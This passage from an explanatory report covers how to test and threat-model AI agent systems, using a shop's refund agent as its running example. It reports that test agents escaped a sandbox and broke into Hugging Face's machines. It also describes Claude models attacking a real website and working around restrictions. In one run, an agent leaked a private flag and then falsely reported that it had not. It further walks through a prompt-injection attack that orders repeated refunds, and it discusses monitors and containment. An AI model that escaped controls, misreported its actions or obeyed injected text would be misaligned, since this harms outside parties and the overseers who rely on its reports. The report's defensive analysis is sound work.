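In July 2026, SGAISI published a procedure for testing whole systems. It adapts the *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a set of voluntary guidelines from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). Applied to the refund agent, the procedure runs as follows.

1. *Risks.* The shop lists the ways in which the agent could fail, what each failure would cost, and what happens if a safeguard breaks. The list includes tools that go offline or return garbled data. The costliest risks get the most testing.
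2. *Environment.* Testers work on a faithful copy of the production system and reach the agent as customers do. A sandbox keeps them from moving real money.
3. *Data.* The shop maps the kinds of request it receives, such as broken goods, late returns, angry customers and attempted fraud, and writes cases for each. It tries a small sample first and compares the invented emails with real ones.
4. *Metrics.* Testers score both the outcome and the route to it. The route includes which records the agent opened and whether its account of its actions is true. Checking the exact order of tool calls suits a fixed workflow, but it can penalise a flexible agent that reaches the correct refund another way.
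5. *Component tests.* If the whole system falls short, the shop looks for the part responsible. After a data leak, it would check whether a tool fetched too much, the prompt was unclear or the filter let the message through.
6. *Thresholds.* Some failures, such as paying a stranger, may be unacceptable at any rate. For others, the shop can compare the agent with its previous version, with human staff or with a similar product.

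IMDA sets no universal pass mark, because a medical diagnosis tool needs to be more accurate than a tool for general customer questions. It sets thresholds before testing begins. This is safer because a team that sees its results first may be tempted to choose a threshold it has already passed.

SGAISI advises evaluators to fix any unacceptable failure they find and test again until it is gone. But if the shop keeps adjusting its prompt until the agent passes on the same 200 emails, it may have fixed the failure only for those emails, so it needs new ones for the final test.

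AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* describes a pilot of this kind of testing, which matched 17 organisations deploying AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms.

### What Singapore and Korea found

The AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea have tested whether agents can complete routine office and customer-service tasks without leaking sensitive data when nobody is attacking the system. Each institute built its own scaffold and test environment, so the exercise also shows how much results depend on the setup.

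Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) reports large differences between the institutes' results in the first round. Each institute ran three models ten times on each of 11 tasks. The best model was fully correct and fully safe in 39 percent of its runs in Singapore but 8 percent in Korea. The institutes attribute the gap to differences in setup and scaffolding.

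The Singapore and Korean institutes refined the tests and ran a second round, which *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) reported in June. Each institute wrote six tasks, and both ran all 12 with three large models. They agreed on the scaffold's main features and shared the scoring criteria, but some differences remained. In Singapore's version, the scaffold alternated between the agent and a simulated customer, while in Korea's, the agent had to call a tool to ask the customer anything. The table shows how often each agent was fully correct and fully safe.

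| Tasks written by | Model | Singapore's setup | Korea's setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | A | 16.7% | 15.0% |
| Singapore | B | 58.3% | 35.0% |
| Singapore | C | 23.3% | 26.7% |
| Korea | A | 21.4% | 20.0% |
| Korea | B | 36.4% | 31.7% |
| Korea | C | 19.2% | 18.3% |

In five of the six pairs, the two results are within five percentage points of each other, although Baek and colleagues stress how hard the results were to reproduce. Each figure comes from about 60 runs, so gaps of that size could easily be chance. The exception is Model B on Singapore's tasks. Almost all of that gap comes from correctness, because the model was fully safe in at least 98 percent of runs in both setups. The setup could also change which model looked best. On Korea's tasks, Model B met the most correctness criteria in Singapore's setup, and Model A met the most in Korea's.

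Agents that completed a task correctly did not always handle data safely. In one Singapore task, a pushy customer asks about a late laptop and demands the supplier's name and prices, which the agent must not reveal. In Singapore's setup, Models A and C met every correctness criterion in every run of this task, but none of those runs was fully safe.

Another task used a refund agent much like the shop's. The customer's record carried an internal risk flag, so the agent had to pass the case to a supervisor without mentioning the flag. In one run, the agent noted in its reasoning that it must keep the flag private, then copied the flag into a message to the customer, and finally reported that it had not revealed the flag. A tester who read only the reasoning and the final report would have passed this agent.

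A weak agent can also look safe because it never gets far enough to do harm. The institutes therefore marked a safety criterion "not applicable" if the agent never reached the relevant step. In Korea's setup, the weakest model in the first round never reached that step for 82 percent of the safety criteria, so its score of 60 percent on the rest came from only 47 checks.

None of these agents was a commercial product, and the second round used the same model to play the customers and judge the results. When people checked a sample of runs from the first round, they disagreed with the automated judge on 18 percent of the safety scores. The exact rates are therefore uncertain, but it is clear enough that agents disclosed private data in some runs.

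A common objection to testing configurations is that the results are hard to compare, as the gap between the two setups in the first round illustrates. SGAISI lists this as an unsolved problem and calls for shared reporting standards. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that an easily compared score has limited value if it measures the wrong thing, and they suggest testing every model in the same set of standard scaffolds. That would make models comparable, but it would not show how they perform in the shop's own scaffold. A shop choosing between two finished products needs to test each in its own scaffold, using the same emails and scoring for both. To judge an update, it needs only to compare the new version with the old one.

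### How quickly configurations multiply

A second objection is that there are too many configurations to test. For example, a small software company might sell the refund agent to many shops and let each shop choose its settings.

| Setting | Choices |
|---|---|
| Model | 3 |
| System prompt, one for each market | 4 |
| Five optional tools, each on or off | 2⁵ = 32 |
| Memory, on or off | 2 |
| Output filter, old or new version | 2 |
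| Approval threshold | 3 |

That gives 3 × 4 × 32 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 4,608 configurations. Testing each with 200 emails would take 921,600 runs, which would cost about $460,000 at 50 cents a run. The company might have to start again after any new release of the scaffold.

The company can cut this number sharply. If one of the five tools is the payment tool, half of the configurations cannot pay anyone and need no test for wrong payments. Customers may use only 20 or 30 of the rest. The company could also use a method from software testing and choose a small set of configurations in which every pair of choices appears at least once. There are 12 pairings of model and prompt, so the set needs at least 12 configurations, and usually only a few more. Testing 15 configurations on 200 emails each would take 3,000 runs and cost $1,500.

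Pairwise testing would include every pairing of a model with a prompt, the kind of combination that mattered in Vishwarupe and colleagues' stress test, but it can miss a failure that depends on three settings at once. For example, the agent might pay the same refund twice only when memory is off, the payment tool is on and the approval threshold is at its highest. The 15 configurations might not include that combination, so a shop that uses it would have to test its own configuration to find the fault.

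## Security threat modelling and the trust boundary

Testing the refund agent on 200 typical emails shows how it treats ordinary customers. The test is much weaker evidence of how the agent would handle a thief, who can search for the one wording that works and send it as often as necessary. Security engineers design for the thief. They start with what someone might steal or damage, then examine the system made up of everything that has to work to prevent it.

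### How engineers choose the system

Adam Shostack's textbook *Threat Modeling* (2014) organises threat modelling around four questions: what are you building, what can go wrong, what should you do about it, and did you do a decent job?

1. List the assets, meaning the things worth protecting, such as money or customers' records.
2. List the adversaries, with what each one wants and can already do.
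3. Draw the data flows: a box for every program, store and outside party, and an arrow wherever data or commands pass between them.
4. Mark the arrows that cross a trust boundary, such as the one between the shop and its incoming mail.
5. Ask what can go wrong at each crossing. Many engineers use STRIDE, a checklist from Microsoft that covers spoofing (posing as someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying an action afterwards), information disclosure, denial of service, and elevation of privilege (gaining powers one should not have).
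6. Choose a control for each serious threat, and decide which part will enforce it.

The *attack surface* is every point where an adversary can put something into the system or get something out. The *trusted computing base* is the set of parts that must work correctly for a given security rule to hold. The US Defense Department's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1985), known as the Orange Book, defined the term. "Trusted" means that the rule depends on the part, whether or not the part is trustworthy. Anything outside the base can fail or come under an attacker's control without breaking the rule. Engineers try to keep the base small because they have to check everything in it.

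### Two formal precedents

Governments had to decide what counts as "the system" long before AI agents existed, because they buy software that must be certified. Under the Common Criteria, an international standard, laboratories evaluate the security claims that vendors make for their products. The first part of the standard, *Introduction and General Model* (2022), calls what is being evaluated the *target of evaluation*. It can be a whole product, part of a product or several products together. One of the standard's examples is a database application without the remote client software that people normally use with it.

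The vendor describes the target in a document that lists the threats the target must counter and the policies it must enforce. The document also lists assumptions about the environment, such as a locked server room or trained administrators. The laboratory takes these assumptions as true and does not check whether any particular buyer meets them. A certificate therefore supports the claim that, if the environment is as described, the product does what the vendor states.

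Microsoft had Windows 2000 evaluated against the *Controlled Access Protection Profile* (1999), a set of requirements from the US National Security Agency for systems whose users are assumed to be a non-hostile and well-managed community. That assumption might hold on an office network but not on the open internet, and a buyer who saw only the certificate could easily have missed it.

US federal agencies draw an *authorization boundary*, which NIST sets out in *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-37, 2018). This boundary encloses all components that a senior official authorises for operation, and the official formally accepts the risk of operating them. The boundary can include people and processes as well as technology, but it excludes connected systems that have their own authorisation. NIST advises against a boundary so wide that managing the risk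 becomes unwieldy, or so narrow that the agency has to manage many small systems separately.

The two approaches would probably give different units for the refund agent. A vendor that sells the payment check could make that software the target of evaluation and list an attentive approver among its assumptions. The shop's owner, as the authorising official, would have to include the approver, because the approver's mistakes cost the shop money. The rented model would remain an outside service, but the owner would still have to accept the risk of relying on it.

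### The refund agent's data flows

The shop's main assets are its money, its customers' records and the credential that lets software issue payments. We assume the adversary can send any number of emails and may have placed a real order, but has no access to the shop's computers or staff accounts. Attacks by a dishonest employee would need a separate analysis.

| Crossing | What the adversary could try | A control outside the model |
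|---|---|---|
| Customer's email into the prompt | Adding text that looks like the shop's instructions | None that stops all such text, so limit what later steps can do |
| Prompt to the AI company's servers | Getting customer data sent there needlessly | Send only the records that the request needs |
| Model's request to the order database | Reading another customer's order | Search only the orders of the customer who signed in |
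| Model's request to the payment tool | Getting paid too much, twice or to the wrong card | Check the card and amount against the order records |
| Model's notes into memory | Leaving text that steers later requests | Keep a separate memory for each customer |
| Model's reply to the customer | Extracting private data | Filter the reply and fix its recipient |
| Case summary to the approver | Winning approval with a false account | Show the order records beside the agent's summary |

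Unless each customer has a separate memory store, an email that arrives today could affect how the agent treats somebody else next week. The database control also depends on an identity check outside the agent. Anyone can forge a sender's address, so the customer has to sign in or prove her identity some other way.

### From a customer's email to the payment tool

Suppose a thief buys a $190 kettle and writes that it arrived broken. Below the complaint, the thief adds a paragraph that looks like a notice from the shop's management, telling the agent to issue the refund five times. This is *prompt injection*, an attack in which an adversary puts instructions into text that the model will read as part of its work.

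1. The email reader fetches the message. It has not malfunctioned, because its job is to fetch mail from strangers.
2. The scaffold adds the message to the prompt that already holds the refund policy. It can label the text as coming from a customer, but the label is only more text, and nothing forces the model to respect it.
3. The model may ignore the false notice. If it does not, it requests five payments of $190.
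4. The payment tool receives five well-formed requests that carry the shop's own authority.
5. The approval rule never applies, because each payment is under $200. The shop loses $950 on a $190 kettle.

Norm Hardy described this type of failure in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). His example was a compiler that had permission to write to a directory of billing records. A user without that permission named the billing file as the compiler's output file, and the compiler overwrote it. The compiler used its own authority to carry out the user's instruction, as the refund agent does for the thief.

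In a related attack called SQL injection, text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers defend well against this by sending the command and the data separately, so the database never treats the data as a command. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (2025), in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, points out that language models have no such division between instructions and data, and warns that a complete remedy for prompt injection may never exist. Australia's cyber agency says it cannot be fixed and urges organisations to put controls in the harness, according to iTnews' *ASD says prompt injection in AI cannot be fixed*.

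A threat model therefore treats the model as a part that hostile text may steer, however well it does in tests, and asks what the rest of the system would then allow. For payments, the answer can be exact. Let P be the price paid for an order, R the total already refunded on it, and x the refund that the model now requests. The payment service pays only if

R + x ≤ P

and sends the money only to the card that paid. R starts at zero and every payment keeps it at or below P, so no series of requests can take the total above P, whatever the email said. The argument needs three conditions:

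- Every payment goes through this check, because only the payment service holds the credential.
- The service reads P, R and the card from order records that neither the model nor the customer can change.
- It checks and updates R in a single step. Otherwise, two requests arriving together could both pass against the old total.

The approval rule should likewise apply to R + x rather than to x alone, so that the second $190 request goes to the approver even for an expensive order. The shop also needs a daily limit on unapproved refunds, since a thief could place 30 orders of $150 and falsely report every item broken, for a total of $4,500. With a limit of $2,000 a day, the shop would lose at most that much before a person reviewed the claims. However, honest customers would wait longer on days when valid claims exceed the limit.

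Whether the model belongs in the unit of evaluation depends on the claim, even for one agent with a fixed design. The rule that an order's refunds never exceed its price has a small trusted computing base, which consists of the payment service, the order records and the machines they run on, and excludes the model. But if the shop wants to refund only goods that really arrived broken, the trusted computing base for that rule includes the model, because in most cases nothing else assesses the complaint.

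### How well models resist prompt injection

The alternative to limiting the damage is to measure how often the model follows an attacker's instructions. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an early standard test, has 97 ordinary tasks, such as handling email and online banking, and 629 security cases in which a tool returns hostile text. Its results for GPT-4o, now an old model, show the benefits and drawbacks of several defences.

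| Defence | Tasks completed when nobody attacks | Attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 58% |
| Repeat the user's request after each tool result | 86% | 28% |
| Detector that looks for injected instructions | 41% | 8% |
| Choose the permitted tools before reading any outside data | 73% | 7% |

The detector stopped most attacks but also interfered with much of the agent's legitimate work. Choosing the tools in advance stopped about as many attacks and let the agent complete far more of its ordinary tasks, but it fails when the task needs the same tools as the attack, as in 17 percent of the test cases. The refund agent has this problem because it needs the payment tool to serve honest customers, and an attacker can get overpaid through the same tool.

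These rates also depend on how hard the attacker tries. US government researchers reported in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025) that new attacks raised the success rate against an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 11 to 81 percent on AgentDojo tasks. In another of their tests, making 25 attempts instead of one raised the average rate from 57 to 80 percent. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules). By adapting their attacks to each defence, they succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of them, although the original evaluations of most had found attack success rates near zero. Underhill (2026), in *AI Agent Harnesses Can Change Red Teaming Results*, reports the security firm Lasso's finding that when an AI agent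 carries out the attack, its scaffold can influence red-teaming performance as much as its model does.

Newer models do much better. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI security, quotes a test of Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in the auto mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. None of the 720 attacks succeeded across 72 scenarios withheld from Anthropic. Willison would love to believe that the problem is solved for these users but wants more independent confirmation.

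By the rule of 3/n, 720 independent failed attacks are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.4 percent. At that rate, a thief who sent 1,000 emails would have about a 98 percent chance of at least one success, whereas repeated attempts don't weaken the payment rule. If attempts within a scenario tend to succeed or fail together, the effective sample is closer to 72 and the upper limit closer to 4 percent. The true rate may well be far lower, but a shop can't learn that from this test, and a thief would choose the most promising attack rather than a typical one.

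### Proving a property of the design

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) extends this approach from a single payment rule to a whole agent, using a system called CaMeL that splits the work.

1. One model sees the user's request but none of the outside data, and writes a short program for the task.
2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the outside data and returns values such as a date or an order number.
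3. Ordinary software runs the program and keeps track of where every value came from.
4. Before each tool call, the software checks those values against a security policy. It can block the call or ask the user.

Hostile text can make the second model return a wrong value, but it cannot add a step to the program. With this guarantee, CaMeL completed 77 percent of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84 percent for an undefended system. It also used nearly three times as many tokens.

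The refund agent's requests come from the untrusted party, so the shop would have to write the program itself. The program would find the order, read the complaint, decide whether to refund, and pay the original card. A false notice in an email could then no longer trigger extra payments. The thief could still lie about the kettle, and the second model might still return "arrived broken", because CaMeL's guarantee covers only what the agent does with the text, not whether the text is true.

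A proof also covers only the rule as its designers stated it. Anthropic's Claude chat has a tool that fetches web pages, and an attacker could try to leak private data by putting it in the address of a page. Willison's *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets* explains that software limits which addresses the tool can visit, allowing those that the user typed or that a search returned. This rule does not depend on Claude's judgement, but Ayush Paul found that it also allowed another kind of address, which left a gap. Engineers therefore still have to test a fixed rule, but they can close a gap like this one with a definite change, whereas retraining a model against one attack leaves them unsure about the next.

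The evidence favours both enforcing a fixed limit on anything the shop must not lose and using measured attack rates to judge how often the agent will make smaller mistakes within that limit.

### What current guidance recommends

OWASP is a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks. Its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (2026) begins with agent goal hijacking, the kind of attack in the kettle example. The list also includes tool misuse, poisoned memory and the exploitation of people's trust in agents, all of which appear in the shop's table of crossings. OWASP recommends giving an agent no more autonomy than its task needs.

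NIST is adapting the controls that federal agencies already use. In August 2025 it proposed sets of controls for several uses of AI, including separate sets for single agents and groups of agents. Six cyber agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US take a similar approach in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which strongly recommends fitting agent risks into an organisation's existing security arrangements. A shop with a payment-fraud policy, for example, can then extend it to the agent instead of starting again.

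Australia has also tightened its advice on approval. An earlier control recommended that AI applications flag risky actions, as defined by each organisation, for a person to approve. The revised control, in the Australian Signals Directorate's *ISM September 2026 changes* (2026), recommends that applications require human approval before any sensitive or high-impact action. The shop still has to decide whether a $150 refund is high-impact. Software vendors are moving in the same direction. *Agent harness engineering* (Shaket, 2026), written for Red Hat, calls for infrastructure to enforce permissions, sandboxing and policy even as more abilities move into the model.

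### The Hugging Face incident

A test of an agent also needs a threat model. The tester gives the agent tools, places it in a sandbox and connects the sandbox to other computers. If the tester has removed the model's safeguards to measure its full ability, the sandbox may be the only thing preventing a capable agent from accessing other people's systems.

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI ran the test on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a research model that it never intended to release. The research model was responsible for most of the activity. Both models ran without the cyber safeguards, system prompts and automatic review that OpenAI uses in its products.

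The test machines had no direct internet access, but they could reach a shared internal service that supplied software packages, and that service could reach the internet. The service was therefore part of the trusted computing base for keeping agents inside the test environment.

- **May.** Agents began leaving messages for one another on the package service, and some reached the internet.
- **27 June.** A monitoring tool raised an alert about activity in the research environment. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run but advised that the run did not have to stop.
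- **5–7 July.** After an outage, staff found that agents had gained administrator control of the service. They took it offline, fixed the known problems and resumed cyber tests.
- **8–13 July.** Agents got out again through a different, previously unknown flaw. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions to their test, used credentials that other people had exposed online, and ran code on 41 of its production machines.
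- **16–21 July.** Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI connected it to its own tests on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several service credentials. The company found no evidence of tampering with its public models or datasets. Its investigators first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the providers' safeguards could not distinguish investigators from attackers and blocked the requests. The investigators then used an open-weight model on their own machines. This is a real example of the missing context that Narayanan and Kapoor illustrated with phishing emails.

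After the incident, OpenAI measured how readily a model attacks out-of-scope infrastructure during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the production Codex harness and system prompt could reduce this tendency to less than 1 percent of its level under the simpler prompts used for research models. This result offers some reassurance about the released agent, but it could not have shown that the test was safe to run, because the test that affected Hugging Face used a different configuration.

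Both companies then changed their systems. OpenAI removed the package service from the affected research environment and now bars high-risk tests from reaching the internet directly or through another service. It also requires stronger sandboxes with two independent layers of network control. Monitors examine the agents' reasoning and actions, and staff are expected to pause the work if they cannot rule out a serious alert within 30 minutes. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. Hugging Face fixed the flaws in its dataset processing, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials.

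### Real websites in Anthropic's tests

The agents at OpenAI broke through a barrier, but in some of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests the barrier existed only in the prompt. Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, although a misconfiguration had connected the simulation to the internet, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. One model uploaded a malicious software package to a public index, and another attacked a real company's website in four separate runs. All four cases occurred in tests built by the same outside partner.

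Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes further cases from tests and internal work. Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and worked around restrictions on data and on its own web-fetching tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and judges that the cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported in July and September.

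*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations. The company also built a classifier to detect attempts to escape a test and unexpected internet access. When the classifier flags an action, it blocks it, ends the task and alerts a person, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. A search of recent transcripts found several misconfigured sandboxes that models had made use of, but none had led to the compromise of an outside system. The drawback of cutting web access is that an agent that will browse the real web once deployed now has to be tested on a copy of it.

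On 12 November the Australian government published the Australian Signals Directorate's advice on this problem, *Securing AI testing environments*. It applies mainly to tests in which agents can run code or reach networks, or in which testers have reduced the model's safeguards. It advises testers to work out first how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions or network access, then give it few permissions and credentials that expire quickly, and rehearse an emergency shutdown. The agency also cautions against relying solely on prompts or the model's own safeguards. Anthropic's misconfigured simulation shows why, because the model was told there was no internet access while it was still connected.

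### Harm without an intruder

A threat model depends on its lists of assets and adversaries. OpenAI had designed its controls for the threats it knew about at the time, including uncontrolled network traffic and forbidden destinations. It did not expect the agents to pool their discoveries through a package service. The agents also attacked Hugging Face, though nobody had told them to. A threat model that covered only outside attackers would have left them out, so testers now have to list the agent under test as a possible adversary.

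Threat modelling is also poor at finding harm from actions that the rules permit. Suppose the refund agent receives 1,000 valid claims a month, worth $80 each on average, and wrongly refuses 5 percent of them. Customers lose $4,000 a month, even though no hostile text enters the system, no data leaks and the agent follows every payment rule. The shop could list customers' valid claims as an asset, but it would still have no attacker to keep out and no boundary crossing to guard. To find the errors, it would have to check a sample of the agent's refusals against which items had arrived broken.

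## Including human operators and the organisation

In the shop's threat model, a person checks every refund over $200 and sees the order records beside the agent's summary. The analysis doesn't show how often she will catch a false claim, because that depends on her workload, her attention and what the screen shows her. A tester can find out only by including her in the unit of evaluation. For some risks, the unit may have to be a whole company.

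### Safety as a property of the whole system

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that safety is a property of the whole system in use, including its operators and managers, not of any single component. Accidents can happen even when every component does what its designers specified. Suppose the refund agent summarises each complaint accurately, and the approver grants a refund whenever the complaint would justify one if true. The agent's designers expected the approver to check the facts, but she thought the agent had already done so. The agent and the approver could both pass separate tests, and the shop would still pay false claims.

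McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, call this tradition "downstream" safety. Its engineers start from a hazard, a situation that could cause harm in a particular setting, and work back to the failures that could produce it. A humanoid robot in a care home needs limits on how hard it can press against a frail resident. In a factory, the same robot may mainly need a reliable way for maintenance staff to switch off its autonomy before starting work. AI companies mostly practise "upstream" safety, which assesses what a model can do, such as help with a cyberattack, largely without reference to any one use.

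The two traditions can interpret the same failure rate very differently. Upstream evaluations sometimes report that attempts to get round a model's rules succeed in tens of percent of cases, while downstream engineers may require fewer than one unsafe failure in a million operations. McDermid and colleagues argue that whether the models are acceptable depends on the use. They want developers to describe how their models tend to fail, so that engineers can work out what each kind of failure would cause in a given setting.

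They also recommend looking for common causes, where one fault defeats several protections at once. For example, if the refund approver reads only the agent's summary, an error in the summary misleads her too, so her approval isn't the second check the shop believes it has.

### Trials in which people changed the result

The clearest evidence that the evaluated system should include people comes from a randomised trial of medical advice. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 UK adults one or two each of ten medical scenarios written by doctors. Participants had to name the conditions they suspected and choose a course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some consulted GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine. Bean and colleagues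 also gave the scenarios directly to the models, then repeated the experiment with a model playing the patient.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| The model, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| A simulated patient advised by the model | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| A real person advised by the model | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The control group chose the right action about as often as the people who used a model, and was better at naming conditions. Much of the loss in performance occurred in the conversations between users and models. In 16 of the 30 transcripts that Bean and colleagues read closely, the user's first message omitted important information. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in 66 to 73 percent of conversations, but users often left it out of their answers.

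The trial took place in late 2024 with models that are now old, and the participants were acting out an illness they did not have. A current model might ask better questions. Scores with simulated patients had no relationship to real people's scores for naming conditions and only a weak one for choosing an action. This result may matter more for testing agents, because evaluators often use a model to play the customer, as the Singapore and Korean institutes did. In a University of Oxford (2026) announcement, senior author Adam Mahdi compares testing with real users to the clinical trials required for new medicines.

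Other people use models much more successfully. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial with 68 students, those with a model named the correct top diagnosis 77.5 percent of the time, compared with 32.4 percent for those without one. Medical students probably know better than the public which symptoms to report and which suggestions to reject. Evaluators who report a score for "the model with a person" therefore need to say who the person was.

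Two biology studies from 2026 address misuse, where the person in question is a would-be attacker. Both used models from around mid-2025.

- Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices written and computer-based problems. Those with access to models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. But the models often scored higher alone than the novices did with their help.
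- Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, put 153 novices in a real laboratory for eight weeks. Only 4 of the 77 people with models completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 with only the internet. With so few successes, the trial could not rule out that models more than doubled the completion rate or cut it by three quarters.

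A written test of the model alone would have poorly predicted what these novices could do at a laboratory bench. The gap between a model's test results and what people can do with it should be smaller when an agent can do the whole job itself. In AISI's test on the Zero Energy network, the only human contribution was a single instruction, so adding a novice to the system being evaluated would have changed little.

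People can badly misjudge their own results, as a trial in software development shows. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) had 16 developers complete 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and randomly allowed or barred AI for each task. When AI was allowed, most developers used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, yet the developers believed afterwards that it had cut their time by 20 percent. The trial compares people with and without AI, so it does not show how the models would have performed alone.

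That slowdown is probably out of date. In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers. The ten returning developers needed an estimated 18 percent less time with AI, and the 47 new recruits needed 4 percent less, although both uncertainty ranges included zero. METR considers these estimates unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time saved. Between 30 and 50 percent of the developers said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, and some lost track of their hours because they worked on other things while an agent ran.

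### How much freedom users give an agent

Usage records show what people do outside the set tasks of a trial. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses millions of interactions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and with models that customers run in their own products.

New users of Claude Code, with fewer than 50 sessions, let the agent run without approving any actions in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions do so in over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for people with around 10 sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

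In customers' own products, people had some involvement in 87 percent of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67 percent on the most complex ones. These figures are upper limits, because Claude classified the calls and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none.

The longest uninterrupted runs also grew steadily, from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. Their length did not jump when new models came out, which suggests that better models were not the only cause. Anthropic concludes that the model, the user and the product together determine how autonomously an agent works, and that tests before release cannot fully capture this. In the notation of Vishwarupe and colleagues, autonomy is part of B, and a tester who knows only M and S cannot predict it.

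The records are good evidence that users' habits differ and change with experience, but weaker evidence that experienced users supervise well. An interruption shows only that someone stepped in, and the study doesn't count errors that nobody noticed. Anthropic uses the findings to argue against rules requiring a person to approve every action. It sells Claude Code, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but other evidence also points to problems with constant approval. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, a 2026 study of 290 reports of agents damaging files, found that user review played a part in 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched approvals off, and in 31, the approval prompt did not make clear what the command would do. Some reports involved both.

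### What an approver catches

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) measured how often people miss errors in a coding agent's work. Each of 36 participants did six programming tasks with the agent, and in two of the tasks the agent's code had an error that the supplied checks did not reveal. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions. They fixed 28 of the 71 errors, or 39 percent. In 34 of the 43 cases where the error remained, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

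Beginners fixed 17 percent of the hidden errors, and advanced programmers fixed 57 percent. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Participants may also be more likely to fix a hidden error just after seeing the agent fail. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when the agent completed a task correctly in between. The second group had only six people, so this comparison is suggestive at best.

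A better display may not make human overseers more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes a new display of an agent's assumptions and the task's requirements. People who used it found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve.

The shop can measure its own approver in a similar way. Suppose 1,000 refund requests over $200 reach her each month, and 50 are false claims averaging $300. A tester who replaces her with a script that approves everything will report a loss of $15,000 a month. With a script that refuses everything, the tester will report no loss, but the shop will turn away 950 honest customers. The shop could find out what she does as follows.

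1. It mixes 100 invented false claims into her queue over five months. A sudden run of them would put her on her guard. She knows that the shop runs such tests but not which claims are invented, and the payment software blocks any money on them.
2. For each request, the software records her decision, how long she took, how many requests were waiting and whether she opened the order records.
3. The shop counts how many invented claims she caught. It also checks a sample of her refusals, to see how many honest customers she turned away.

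Suppose she catches 45 of 50 invented claims in the mornings, when she handles 20 requests an hour, and 20 of 50 in the afternoons, when she handles 80. Her overall catch rate is 65 percent. If the real false claims arrive evenly through the day, she misses about 17.5 a month, which costs the shop $5,250. The shop cannot yet tell whether the workload or the time of day causes the afternoon drop, but it could find out by testing her on an afternoon with fewer requests.

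The shop would have learned very little from her approval rate alone. A perfect approver would approve 950 of the 1,000 requests, or 95 percent. Someone who refused 50 requests at random would have the same approval rate but catch only two or three of the 50 false claims.

Measuring the agent and the approver together also reveals effects that separate tests miss. Suppose an update halves the false claims that the agent passes on each month, from 50 to 25, but the approver then sees so few that she reads less carefully and her catch rate falls from 65 to 30 percent. 17.5 false claims still get through each month, so the shop loses as much money as before.

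An attacker could also wear the approver down on purpose. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes work at Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to cause "approval fatigue", in which people stop examining what they approve. The attacker could send dozens of honest-looking claims before the false one. The approver's catch rate on a normal day may therefore overstate how much she would catch during an attack.

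### The company as the unit

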